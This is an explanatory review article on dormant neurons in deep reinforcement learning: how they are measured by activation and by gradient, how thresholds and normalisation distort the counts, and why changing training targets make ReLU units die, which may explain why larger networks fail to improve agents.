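# Dormant neurons in deep reinforcement learning and the failure of larger networks to improve agents

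## Deep reinforcement learning and its trouble with larger networks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and it has produced programs that play video games and control simulated robots. In many of these programs, a growing share of the network's units, or neurons, becomes almost inactive during training. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many of the same programs also improve little or get worse when given a larger network, although larger networks usually help in other kinds of machine learning. The evidence is mixed on whether dormant neurons explain this second problem. They could, because a dormant neuron contributes almost nothing, so adding more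 of them would do little to help.

### Agents, rewards and values

The learning program, called the agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes a state $s$, picks an action $a$, and receives a numerical reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Its rule for picking actions is its policy. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay.

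Most of the agents discussed here learn a value function. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Nobody hands the agent these values, so a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ estimates them. After each observed step, training changes $\theta$ to reduce the temporal-difference loss:

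$$L(\theta) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The first two terms inside the bracket form the bootstrapped target, which combines one real reward with the agent's own estimate of the rewards that follow. That estimate comes from the target network $Q_{\bar\theta}$, a delayed copy of the main network, so that the target does not shift with every update. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the target network's estimate for the best next action is 10. The target is then 10.9. If the main network's current estimate is 8, the loss is 2.9 squared, and the update raises the estimate.

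The targets still change despite the delay, because the copy eventually follows the main network and gives the same step in the game a new target. In supervised learning, the ordinary kind of training on labelled examples, a photograph of a cat keeps the label "cat" throughout. The inputs in reinforcement learning also shift, because a better policy leads the agent into different states.

A deep Q-network (DQN) is the simplest agent of this kind. One network estimates the values, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random actions. This works when there are only a few actions, such as the positions of a joystick. A robot's joints accept a continuous range of forces, and for such tasks researchers mostly use two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates future reward and learns from a temporal-difference loss like the one above. The actor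 chooses the actions and learns to favor those for which the critic's estimates are high. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is the most common example in this literature.

Both DQN and SAC store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explained that random sampling breaks the strong correlation between successive moments in a game. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard values as 0.25 for DQN (one update every four steps) and 1 for SAC. A higher ratio trains the agent more on the same experience, which is attractive when experience is hard to collect, but in practice it often makes the agent perform worse.

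### Neurons, layers and size

A neuron in such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The usual function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. A ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its output is zero, so the gradient never adjusts the weights of a neuron that outputs zero on every input.

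Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Width is the number of neurons per layer, and depth is the number of layers. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the number of weights in a fully connected network grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth. Agents that play from images start with an encoder, a stack of convolutional layers that slide small filters across the image and turn it into features.

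Two additions to this plain design come up repeatedly. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's values separately for each input, so that they have a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal and the gradient can bypass the layer.

### Where researchers test agents, and how they add up the scores

The Arcade Learning Environment offers dozens of Atari 2600 games as tests, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) attributes much of its appeal to the games' variety. Researchers usually rescale each game's score so that random play counts as 0 and a human player as 1. Atari 100K is a 26-game version that allows the agent very little experience, which encourages designers to use high replay ratios.

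Continuous control benchmarks are commonly built on MuJoCo, a physics engine that simulates jointed bodies and their contacts. The older MuJoCo tasks use incompatible scoring scales. As *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) describes, the DeepMind Control Suite also uses MuJoCo but keeps the reward for each of 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, so every task has a maximum score of 1,000. Its tasks range from bodies with one controlled joint to a simulated dog with 38 action dimensions. The dog and humanoid tasks make up the hard group, and much of the work on large networks uses them.

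Results vary widely between runs that differ only in their random seed. Many papers therefore report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of four tasks, that means dropping the ten highest and ten lowest of the forty scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended the interquartile mean as more reliable than the mean or the median.

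### The puzzle of size

In supervised learning, larger networks do better so regularly that engineers extrapolate from small models to plan large ones. Reinforcement learning has no comparable method in general use. *Training Larger Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Jha and Kanezaki, 2021) reported that naively adding capacity brought no improvement. Sokar and colleagues saw at most a mild gain when they doubled and then quadrupled the width of a DQN's layers. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) enlarged a critic built as a transformer, the architecture of language models, from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, and average success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks fell from 46% to 6%.

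Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the general difficulty of training deep networks from the effect of changing targets. They trained image classifiers of several widths and depths on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With fixed labels, both shallow and deep networks fitted the data. When the researchers reshuffled the labels at intervals during training, the shallow networks partly recovered after each change, but the deep ones collapsed. Deeper versions of a value-learning agent called PQN collapsed in much the same way on two Atari games. The deep classifiers therefore failed only when their targets changed during training, as targets always do in reinforcement learning.

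Larger networks often fail to improve agents, but not always. On a robot-arm task, *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no benefit from going beyond three layers of 256 neurons. On a harder variant, a fourth layer helped slightly, and two layers were too few for either task. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found something closer to the pattern in supervised learning. Their agent used A2C, an actor-critic method that trains on fresh experience without a replay buffer. In two game-like environments, the best model size grew roughly as computing power raised to the power 0.44 or 0.43, so ten times the computation called for a model about 2.7 times as large. Although they first tuned the batch size and learning rate for each compute budget, the trend in one environment reversed over part of the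 range. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that even SimBa, an architecture designed to scale, performs worse once it is enlarged far enough.

### Lost capacity before 2023

The suspicion that agents waste their networks is older than the term "dormant neuron". Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the features in a value network's penultimate layer, the last one before the output. They collected these features for many states in a matrix $\Phi$ and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, which measure how strongly the features extend in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for nearly all of the total:

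$$\text{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}, \qquad \delta = 0.01$$

On Atari, agents that learned from a fixed dataset ended with an effective rank of only 20 to 100 out of a possible 512. The large network had come to behave like a small one, an effect Kumar and colleagues called implicit under-parameterisation. Four times as much data did not prevent it, and more gradient updates per environment step made it worse. Removing the bootstrapping, so that the network learned from the actual sums of later rewards, did prevent it. Their mathematical analysis, which treats the network as a simpler kind of regression, suggests that each round of fitting smooths the value estimates a little and the next round's targets inherit the smoothing, so the weaker directions fade.

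Low rank and poor scores tended to occur together in these experiments, and Kumar and colleagues claimed only a strong association. Later work weakened even that claim. Klein and colleagues report that in a larger study of agents trained on fixed datasets, the association depended on the learning rate and the activation function, although a collapse to very low rank still reliably identified the poor agents.

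Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well a network could still learn, whereas rank describes what it currently represents. They took 1,000 images of handwritten digits and trained a network to reproduce the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network. They then replaced the target with a new random network and continued training from the current weights, repeating this thirty times with a fixed training budget each time. The error rose on later targets. Lyle and colleagues named this capacity loss; most later papers call it a loss of plasticity, where plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data or targets. They also took saved copies of Atari agents from different points in training and gave each 50,000 steps to fit new random targets. The later copies did modestly worse in most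 games.

In the digit experiment, smaller networks lost the most ability to learn new targets, while networks with around a million parameters got better at learning them as training went on. Taken alone, this would suggest that a larger network protects against the loss. Lyle and colleagues left open whether the agents used on popular benchmarks are large enough, relative to their tasks, to benefit.

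Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the problem to the effect of early experience on the network. In their most extreme test, a SAC agent collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot, trained on them 100,000 times, and then began normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In a second test, an agent making nine updates per step performed poorly, but a freshly initialised agent that inherited its replay buffer learned quickly, which showed that the damage was in the network and not in the collected experience.

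Their remedy was to periodically reinitialise the agent's last layers, or the whole network with SAC, while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops at each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the agent relearns from the stored data. The table gives their interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals. SPR is a value-learning agent that also predicts its own future features, and DrQ is an actor-critic agent that works from images.

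| Agent and benchmark | Layers reinitialised | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari 100K | last of 5, every 20,000 steps | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC, Control Suite | all, every 200,000 steps | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ, Control Suite | last 3 of 7, every 200,000 steps | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The intervals for SAC overlap, so its gain is the least certain. The benefit of resets grew with the replay ratio, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's performance. Larger agents later used resets too. BBF, which reached superhuman scores on Atari 100K with a much bigger network, relied on resets together with weight decay and several other changes, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026).

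### Dormancy as an explanation

None of this earlier work traced the loss to particular neurons. Sokar and colleagues did, by counting those whose average activation is a negligible fraction of their layer's average. They also found that reinitialising such neurons during training improved their agents, and suggested that doing so could be an important part of scaling reinforcement learning. Taken as an explanation of why larger agents fail, the idea contains three claims:

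1. Dormancy rises with size. On the same task and with the same algorithm, a larger network ends up with a larger dormant share, meaning the fraction of its neurons that are dormant.
2. The rise removes the benefit of size. Larger agents stall or decline because of those dormant neurons, and would otherwise have improved.
3. Preventing the rise restores the benefit. If the neurons stay active, a larger agent outperforms a smaller one.

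A larger network can have a higher share of dormant neurons and still have more active ones. A layer of 500 neurons with 20% dormant has 400 active neurons, while a layer of 2,000 with 50% dormant has 1,000. A correlation between rising dormancy and falling scores also doesn't establish which causes the other. Klein and colleagues consider it unclear whether dormant neurons cause the loss of plasticity or merely accompany it.

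To test whether preventing dormancy restores the benefit of larger networks, an experiment must compare small and large agents that receive the same treatment and check whether the larger ones now gain from their size. A treatment that improves both by the same amount does not explain why larger networks fail to help. The treatment must also affect dormancy without changing much else, which is hard to do. A full reset, for instance, revives dormant neurons but also erases the network's overfitting to its early experience.

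## How a neuron is judged dormant

Any claim that larger networks have more dormant neurons rests on a way of counting them. The usual count is the one that Sokar and colleagues introduced. They pass a batch of inputs through the network, average the absolute size of each neuron's output over the batch, and divide by the mean of that quantity across the layer:

$$m_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i^\ell(x)|, \qquad s_i^\ell = \frac{H^\ell\, m_i^\ell}{m_1^\ell + m_2^\ell + \dots + m_{H^\ell}^\ell}$$

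Here $h_i^\ell(x)$ is the activation, or output, of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and $m_i^\ell$ is the average size of that output over inputs drawn from the distribution $D$. The layer has $H^\ell$ neurons. A neuron is $\tau$-dormant if its score $s_i^\ell$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

If a layer has four neurons with mean activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.05, the layer's mean is 0.5, so the scores are 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. The last neuron is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$ but not at $\tau = 0.025$.

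These four scores add up to 4. Sokar and colleagues write that the scores in a layer sum to 1, but under their printed formula the scores average 1, so they sum to the layer's width. The difference matters a great deal when comparing widths. If the scores summed to 1, at most nine neurons in a layer could score above 0.1, and a layer of 512 would always be at least 98% dormant at that threshold. Their thresholds only make sense with the printed formula, under which $\tau = 0.1$ means a tenth of the layer's average at any width.

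### The choice of threshold

At $\tau = 0$, a ReLU neuron counts as dormant only if it outputs zero on every input in the batch. Sokar and colleagues used this strict setting to show that dormancy grows during training. When testing ReDo, their method of periodically reinitialising dormant neurons, they raised the threshold to 0.025 for a DQN at its default replay ratio, and to 0.1 for the other DQN settings and for DrQ(ε), a more sample-efficient value-learning agent. They kept it at 0 for SAC.

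Sokar and colleagues chose these values by how well the agents performed. For a DQN with one update per environment step, they tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.1 worked best. The threshold therefore reflects which neurons were worth reinitialising in that agent, and nobody has shown that a neuron's usefulness changes abruptly when its activation is a tenth of the layer's average. They list the need to tune the threshold as a limitation and suggest that one that adapts during training might work better.

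The share of dormant neurons therefore means little without the threshold used. Even a layer with no silent neurons can have some that fall below a positive threshold, because neurons differ in how active they are. If mean activations followed an exponential distribution, for example, about 9.5% of the neurons would be dormant at $\tau = 0.1$, 2.5% at $\tau = 0.025$, and none at $\tau = 0$.

### The inputs behind the average

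The score uses an average over inputs, which hides how a neuron's activity varies between them. The least active neuron in the example above might output 0.05 on every state, or 5 on one state in a hundred and zero on the rest. Both patterns give a mean of 0.05 and a score of 0.1, but in the second case the neuron could be detecting something rare and important, such as the moment before the agent loses a life.

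If a neuron is rarely active, whether it is judged dormant also depends on the batch size. Sokar and colleagues scored a DQN's neurons on 64 random states. A neuron that responds to one state in a hundred has about a 53% chance of outputting zero on all of them, in which case it would count as dead at $\tau = 0$. With 1,024 states, the chance is negligible. They repeated the count with batches of 32, 64, 256 and 1,024, and the dormant share was approximately the same each time, which suggests that few neurons in their networks respond so rarely. However, they ran these tests with agents whose threshold was 0.1, so the results are weaker evidence about neurons that only output zero.

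He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different input distributions can lead to different conclusions about which neurons are dormant. Drawing a larger batch from the same distribution does not solve this problem. A neuron that responds only to the second level of a game will look dormant until the agent gets there, even if its weights never change. The same issue affects comparisons of network size. If a large agent and a small one play differently, their shares of dormant neurons depend on the states they visit as well as on their networks. Scoring both networks on the same states would remove that difference, but at least one of them would then be tested on states it rarely encounters.

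### What a relative score means when widths differ

Scoring each neuron relative to its own layer makes it easier to compare networks of different sizes. If widening a layer halves every neuron's output, the scores stay the same. The smaller outputs shouldn't make those neurons count as dormant, because the next layer can compensate with larger weights.

The drawback is that a neuron's score depends on the other neurons in its layer. Suppose the four mean activations are 20, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The layer's mean is 5.375, so the first neuron scores about 3.72 and the other three about 0.093 each. At $\tau = 0.1$, the one very active neuron causes the other three to count as dormant, making the layer 75% dormant. Yet each of those three is ten times as active as the least active neuron in the earlier example, and about as active as that layer's average.

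A single outlier has less influence in a wide layer. If all the other neurons are equally active, an outlier in a layer of four must be at least 37 times as active as each of them to lower their scores to 0.1. In a layer of 512, it must be more than 4,600 times as active. A group of outliers can have the same effect with a much smaller difference in activity. If a tenth of the neurons are 91 times as active as the rest, the remaining nine tenths count as dormant at any width. A larger network could therefore show a higher dormant share because activity has become concentrated in a minority of its neurons, even if no additional neurons output zero. The opposite error is also possible, since the dormant share does not rise when all the neurons in a layer become less active in the same proportion. Reporting the share at $\tau = 0$ alongside the share at 0.1 would help to distinguish concentrated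 activity from zero output, because other neurons' activity does not affect whether a neuron outputs zero.

A network's overall dormant share also depends on the relative sizes of its layers. The DQN that Sokar and colleagues used has convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. If each filter counts as one neuron, the fully connected layer contains 76% of the total and largely determines the network's dormant share. Making only that layer four times wider would raise its portion to 93%, which could change the overall share even if the dormant share within each layer stayed the same.

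Some papers use an absolute cut-off instead. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, cite the 2023 definition but print a different formula, which counts a neuron as dormant if its absolute activation is below a small number $\epsilon$, such as $10^{-5}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(|a_i| < \epsilon)}{N} \times 100$$

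None of the eight neurons in the two examples is dormant by this rule. An absolute cut-off is not affected by outliers, but it depends on the overall scale of a layer's outputs, which the relative score removes. A cut-off as low as $10^{-5}$ mostly picks out neurons that are entirely or almost entirely silent, so its count should be closer to a relative count at $\tau = 0$ than to one at $\tau = 0.1$.

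The printed formula also contains no average over inputs. A healthy ReLU neuron outputs zero on any input that makes its sum negative, so without averaging, the count would include healthy neurons in a sparse network, where only a few neurons respond to each input. Sparsity may even be desirable, since Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed higher rewards in agents with sparser features.

### Where activation misleads

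In a plain ReLU network, a neuron that outputs zero on every input contributes nothing and cannot learn from those inputs. This does not hold in many of the architectures that researchers use for larger agents. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, attribute this to residual connections, activation functions other than ReLU, and normalisation layers. All of these can distort a comparison between a small plain network and a large modern one.

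In a layer with a residual connection, measuring a neuron after the addition can be misleading because the sum combines the layer's input with the neuron's own output. If the input is 2.0 and the neuron contributes 0.001, the sum is 2.001, and the neuron looks active although it does almost nothing. If the neuron instead contributes −1.99, the sum is 0.01, and it looks dormant although it has a large effect.

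The choice of activation function affects whether a neuron with a small output can still learn. A leaky ReLU passes positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, often 0.01. A neuron with a sum of −3 then outputs −0.03, which may fall below a tenth of the layer's average, but 1% of the gradient gets through, so the neuron can still learn. Sokar and colleagues replaced ReLU with leaky ReLU in a DQN and found only slightly fewer dormant neurons, which they took as a sign that dormancy is not specific to ReLU. However, some of the neurons they counted may still have been able to recover, unlike dead ReLU neurons.

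The mismatch is greater with the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which maps every sum into the range from −1 to 1. Its slope is $1 - h^2$, where $h$ is the output. The slope is 0.9975 at an output of 0.05, so the gradient passes through almost unchanged, but it is only about 0.02 at an output of 0.99. Neurons with outputs closest to zero therefore reduce the gradient least, while a neuron stuck near 1 has a high activation score and barely learns.

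Layer normalisation makes each neuron's value depend on all the others. Suppose that the four neurons in the outlier example receive sums of 20, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on every input. Normalisation turns them into about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The scores then depend on where in the layer the measurement takes place (the table ignores the learned scale and shift that usually follow normalisation):

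| Point of measurement | Score of the very active neuron | Score of each other neuron |
|---|---|---|
| After ReLU, with no normalisation | 3.72 | 0.093 |
| After normalisation, before ReLU | 2.00 | 0.667 |
| After normalisation and ReLU | 4.00 | 0 |

Depending on where activity is measured, the same three neurons are dormant at $\tau = 0.1$, clearly active, or completely silent. The silence is real in the sense that the neurons do output zero once normalisation has made their sums negative, but a change in the fourth neuron alone could make them active again. A paper that reports dormant shares for a normalised network therefore needs to specify where it measures activity.

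Liu and colleagues tested each case by modifying a SAC agent on Dog Walk, one of the hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, and averaging over three runs. With residual connections, the activation score no longer identified inactive neurons well. With leaky ReLU, it led to many resets early in training and to lower performance. With layer normalisation, it selected neurons inconsistently.

### Scoring neurons by their gradients

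Liu and colleagues propose to measure whether a neuron can still learn, and to ignore how strongly it currently responds. Their measure, GraMa (short for gradient magnitude), keeps the form of the dormancy score but replaces each activation with the size of a gradient of the loss $L$:

$$G_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|\nabla_{h_i^\ell} L(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|\nabla_{h_k^\ell} L(x)|}$$

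(The paper's denominator repeats the index $i$, but the sum must run over $k$.) A neuron is inactive if $G_i^\ell \le \tau$. The threshold is 0.01 in most of the paper's experiments, compared with 0.02 for the activation score. GraMa adds little overhead because training already produces the gradients and there is no need to store every neuron's output.

The two scores agree on dead ReLU units if the gradient is measured after it has passed back through the ReLU, as in Liu and colleagues' proof, because that gradient is zero for a dead unit. The formula, taken literally, uses the gradient at the neuron's output, before that step. This gradient can be well above zero even for a dead unit, because raising the output would change the loss. The converse of the theorem is also false, since a neuron can receive no gradient and still have a large activation.

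One test of whether activation scores agree with GraMa, the gradient-based score, used a fully connected ReLU network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A new category was added every 15 epochs (passes through the data). As training went on, accuracy fell and the share of neurons that GraMa marked as inactive rose. Reinitialising neurons chosen by activation lowered that share and improved accuracy. Choosing them by gradient had a similar effect, so there is little reason to prefer either score in a network this simple.

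The results differ for BRO-net, a continuous-control architecture built from residual blocks with two layer normalisations each. On Dog Walk, Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by activation and by gradient, then checked which ones ReDo reset in a single step. ReDo failed to identify the neurons with low gradients. It also reset a significant number that had high gradients but small activations at that moment, erasing neurons that were still learning.

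This test shows that the two scores disagree, but not which is right, because it defines a neuron's capacity to learn by the size of its gradient. For more independent evidence, Liu and colleagues removed the neurons that each score marked as inactive while a BRO-net agent trained on Dog Walk. Removing neurons with low gradients reduced performance only slightly, and less than removing those with low activations did, so the neurons GraMa selected were more dispensable. The researchers also followed 1,000 neurons that scored below 0.0095 early in training, and none later rose above that level. On a humanoid walking task, resets guided by GraMa outperformed ReDo at the thresholds they sampled between 0 and 0.1.

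GraMa still scores each neuron relative to its layer, so a few neurons with huge gradients can make the others appear inactive. It also depends on the agent's current errors, so a neuron that matters only in states where the agent already predicts well receives little gradient, even though it can still learn.

Neither score fully captures a neuron's effect on the network, since that also depends on its outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron's activation falls a hundredfold, so it may now count as dormant, while the gradient on its incoming weights rises a hundredfold. This may matter less in practice. Sokar and colleagues compared their score with the utility score from Continual Backprop, an earlier neuron-resetting method that does take outgoing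 weights into account. They found similar results on Atari with a fixed schedule of resets, but cautioned that a firm conclusion would need a more thorough analysis.

### Silent and stagnant neurons

He and Liu combine the two kinds of evidence, calling a neuron silent only if its activation and its gradient are both small. They reason that a neuron with a weak output may still be learning. Their activation threshold is loose, at half the layer's average, because the neuron must also meet a gradient condition. For that condition they use the gradient of the network's outputs instead of the loss, which avoids GraMa's dependence on current errors. They average the gradient's absolute value over the neuron's incoming weights, without dividing by a layer average, and require the result to be at most 0.05. In a ReLU network, a neuron that outputs exactly zero on every input also has zero gradient,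 so the gradient condition only makes a difference for neurons whose activation is small but not always zero.

They tested the idea on agents that choose the picture quality of streamed video as network speed varies. The score rewards high quality and penalises stalls and abrupt changes. When the connection alternated between fast and slow periods, resetting silent neurons gave an interquartile mean of 0.504, compared with 0.406 for resetting neurons on low activation alone and 0.181 for no resets. The agent with the best score had more dormant neurons than the one whose resets relied on activation alone. These figures come from two training seeds. On recordings of real network speeds the pattern was similar but much weaker:

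| Neurons reset | Mean video score | Dormant share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.876 | 16.9% |
| Low activation | 0.877 | 5.8% |
| Low gradient | 0.854 | 14.8% |
| Both low | 0.891 | 8.1% |

The confidence intervals on the scores are about ±0.045, larger than any of these gaps, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The drop in the dormant share from 16.9% to 5.8% is much clearer, but it brought no visible improvement in this agent's score.

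Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, add the size of a neuron's weights. The same gradient changes a neuron with small weights proportionally more than one with large weights. For each neuron they divide the norm (overall size) of the gradient on its incoming weights, $g_i$, by the norm of those weights, $w_i$. They average this ratio over an interval of training and compare it with the layer's mean:

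$$\text{UA}_i = \frac{\|g_i\|_2}{\|w_i\|_2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{RUA}_i = \frac{\overline{\text{UA}}_i}{\mathbb{E}_{j \in \ell}\big[\overline{\text{UA}}_j\big]}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the bar marks the average over time, which makes the result less dependent on a single batch. A neuron is stagnant if its relative value is below 0.25. If two neurons both have a gradient norm of 0.01, one whose weights have norm 0.5 gets a ratio of 0.02, while one whose weights have norm 10 gets 0.001. The second neuron may respond strongly and receive as much gradient as its neighbours, so the dormancy score and GraMa may both fail to flag it.

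The measure still uses the raw gradient as a stand-in for how much training changes a neuron. Adam, the common optimiser that Sokar and colleagues used for their agents, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a neuron with small but steady gradients can still change at close to the normal rate. The same caveat applies to GraMa.

Liu, Gao and colleagues studied teams of agents in which a mixing network combines the agents' value estimates into one for the whole team. In that network, the shares of stagnant, dormant and GraMa-inactive neurons followed different trends over training. On a StarCraft combat task, a team trained without ReDo won 51.0% of its games. Resetting dormant neurons with ReDo left the win rate almost unchanged at 50.3%, while resetting stagnant neurons raised it to 55.2%. When the task switched periodically between two types of unit,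 the corresponding win rates were 82.5%, 81.2% and 88.0%. ReDo thus worked better on stagnant neurons, but the two scores may select different numbers of neurons, so part of the gain could come from how many were reset.

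## Why neurons go dormant during training

Agents begin training with few dormant neurons and end with many, so something in training makes neurons dormant. The dead ReLU unit is the easiest case to understand because it results directly from how training adjusts weights.

### How a ReLU unit dies

Write a unit's input sum as $z = w \cdot x + b$, with inputs $x$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ called the bias, and its output as $h$. For a single input, the gradient of the loss $L$ on the weights is

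$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit dies in four steps:

1. One or more updates lower the sum on many inputs at once.
2. The sum is now negative on every input the agent meets, so the unit always outputs zero.
3. The middle factor is zero on all those inputs, and the gradient vanishes.
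4. The weights stop changing, so the sum stays negative.

Suppose a unit has two inputs that each vary between 1 and 2, weights of 0.3 and 0.2, and a bias of −0.4. Its sum ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. If training lowers both weights and the bias by 0.15, the sum ranges from −0.35 to −0.15 and the unit is dead. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* that its weights then stay frozen unless its inputs shift in a suitable direction. Such a shift can happen when training changes the earlier layers. If the first input rose to 4, the sum would be at least 0.1 again.

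A single update can affect so many inputs because they share the same weights. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, work out the effect for plain gradient descent ("preactivation" is another name for the input sum). If an update uses one example $x_n$, the unit's average sum over all the data changes by

$$\Delta m = -\eta\,\delta\,(\mu \cdot x_n + 1)$$

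Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss on the unit's sum for that example, and $\mu$ is the average input. A ReLU layer never outputs negative values, so the bracket is always at least 1 for units in the next layer. An update that lowers a unit's sum on one example therefore also lowers its average sum over all examples. For the unit just described, $\mu$ is (1.5, 1.5), and an example with inputs 2 and 1 gives a bracket of 5.5.

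Updates that raise a unit's activation spread just as widely as those that lower it, so shared weights alone do not make units dormant. For a unit to go dormant, the updates must mostly lower its activation, and changing the training targets is one way to cause this.

### Changing targets

Sokar and colleagues suspected that shifting targets cause dormancy, and first tested this outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for 100 epochs. The number of dormant neurons fell over time when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, with a sharp jump at each shuffle. They ran each condition with three random seeds.

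Sokar and colleagues then tested offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded play. Dormancy still increased, so it does not depend on a changing stream of data. It declined when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones. They concluded that moving targets are the primary source of dormancy.

The experiments support that conclusion for targets but provide less evidence about data. No agent combined fresh data with fixed targets, so changing data could still add to the problem. The random targets also differed from the bootstrapped ones in two ways: they were fixed, and they were unrelated to the game. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counts both changing data and changing targets as causes of lost plasticity, although its theory covers gradients and the network's capacity to fit,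 not dormancy itself.

Nakatsuka and Kubo explain the jumps as a side effect of unlearning the old labels. Suppose a classifier has learned to label a photograph "cat". The units that respond to the photograph have outgoing weights that raise the cat score. After a shuffle the photograph probably has a different label, so training must reduce the cat score, and one way to do that is to make those units less active. The same happens for most photographs at once, and the reductions add up. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, between 82% and 100% of the live units (those not yet dead) shifted towards lower sums in the first 200 updates after a change of labels.

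To test this, Nakatsuka and Kubo blocked the routes by which one example's update affects all the others. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on a long sequence of tasks, each using random labels for CIFAR-10 images. When they subtracted the average only from the network's input, accuracy on tasks 31 to 50 was 11%, where guessing gives 10%. Subtracting the average from the hidden layers' outputs as well raised it to 99%. Over 200 tasks, accuracy fell to 63% because the biases could still drift downwards. Suppressing that drift too kept accuracy at 99%.

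In a further experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of the lost gradient by changing only how strongly a layer's units passed gradients back, leaving their outputs the same at the moment of the change. Restoring the gradient factors to their values from early in training raised accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, depending on the setting. However, on a sequence with real labels, the network with both routes blocked scored 6 to 12 points below the unmodified one on most of the hard tasks, so blocking the routes is not a general remedy.

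A label shuffle is more abrupt than most changes in reinforcement learning, and abruptness affects how much plasticity a network loses. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues re-randomised between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, making smaller changes more often so that the total was the same. Changing all the labels at once caused the most severe loss of plasticity, while changing 1% at a time did little harm. But gradual change does not prevent dormancy in agents. The SAC agents that Sokar and colleagues trained moved their target networks only 0.5% of the way towards the main network with each update, and dead units still accumulated in both actor and critic.

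The optimiser can make a sudden change worse. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's recent size, and with the usual settings the average adapts much faster than the size estimate. Suppose a weight's gradient has stayed at 0.001, then jumps to 0.1 and stays there. Ten updates later, Adam is moving the weight by about 6.5 times the learning rate per update, whereas a steady gradient would move it by the learning rate.

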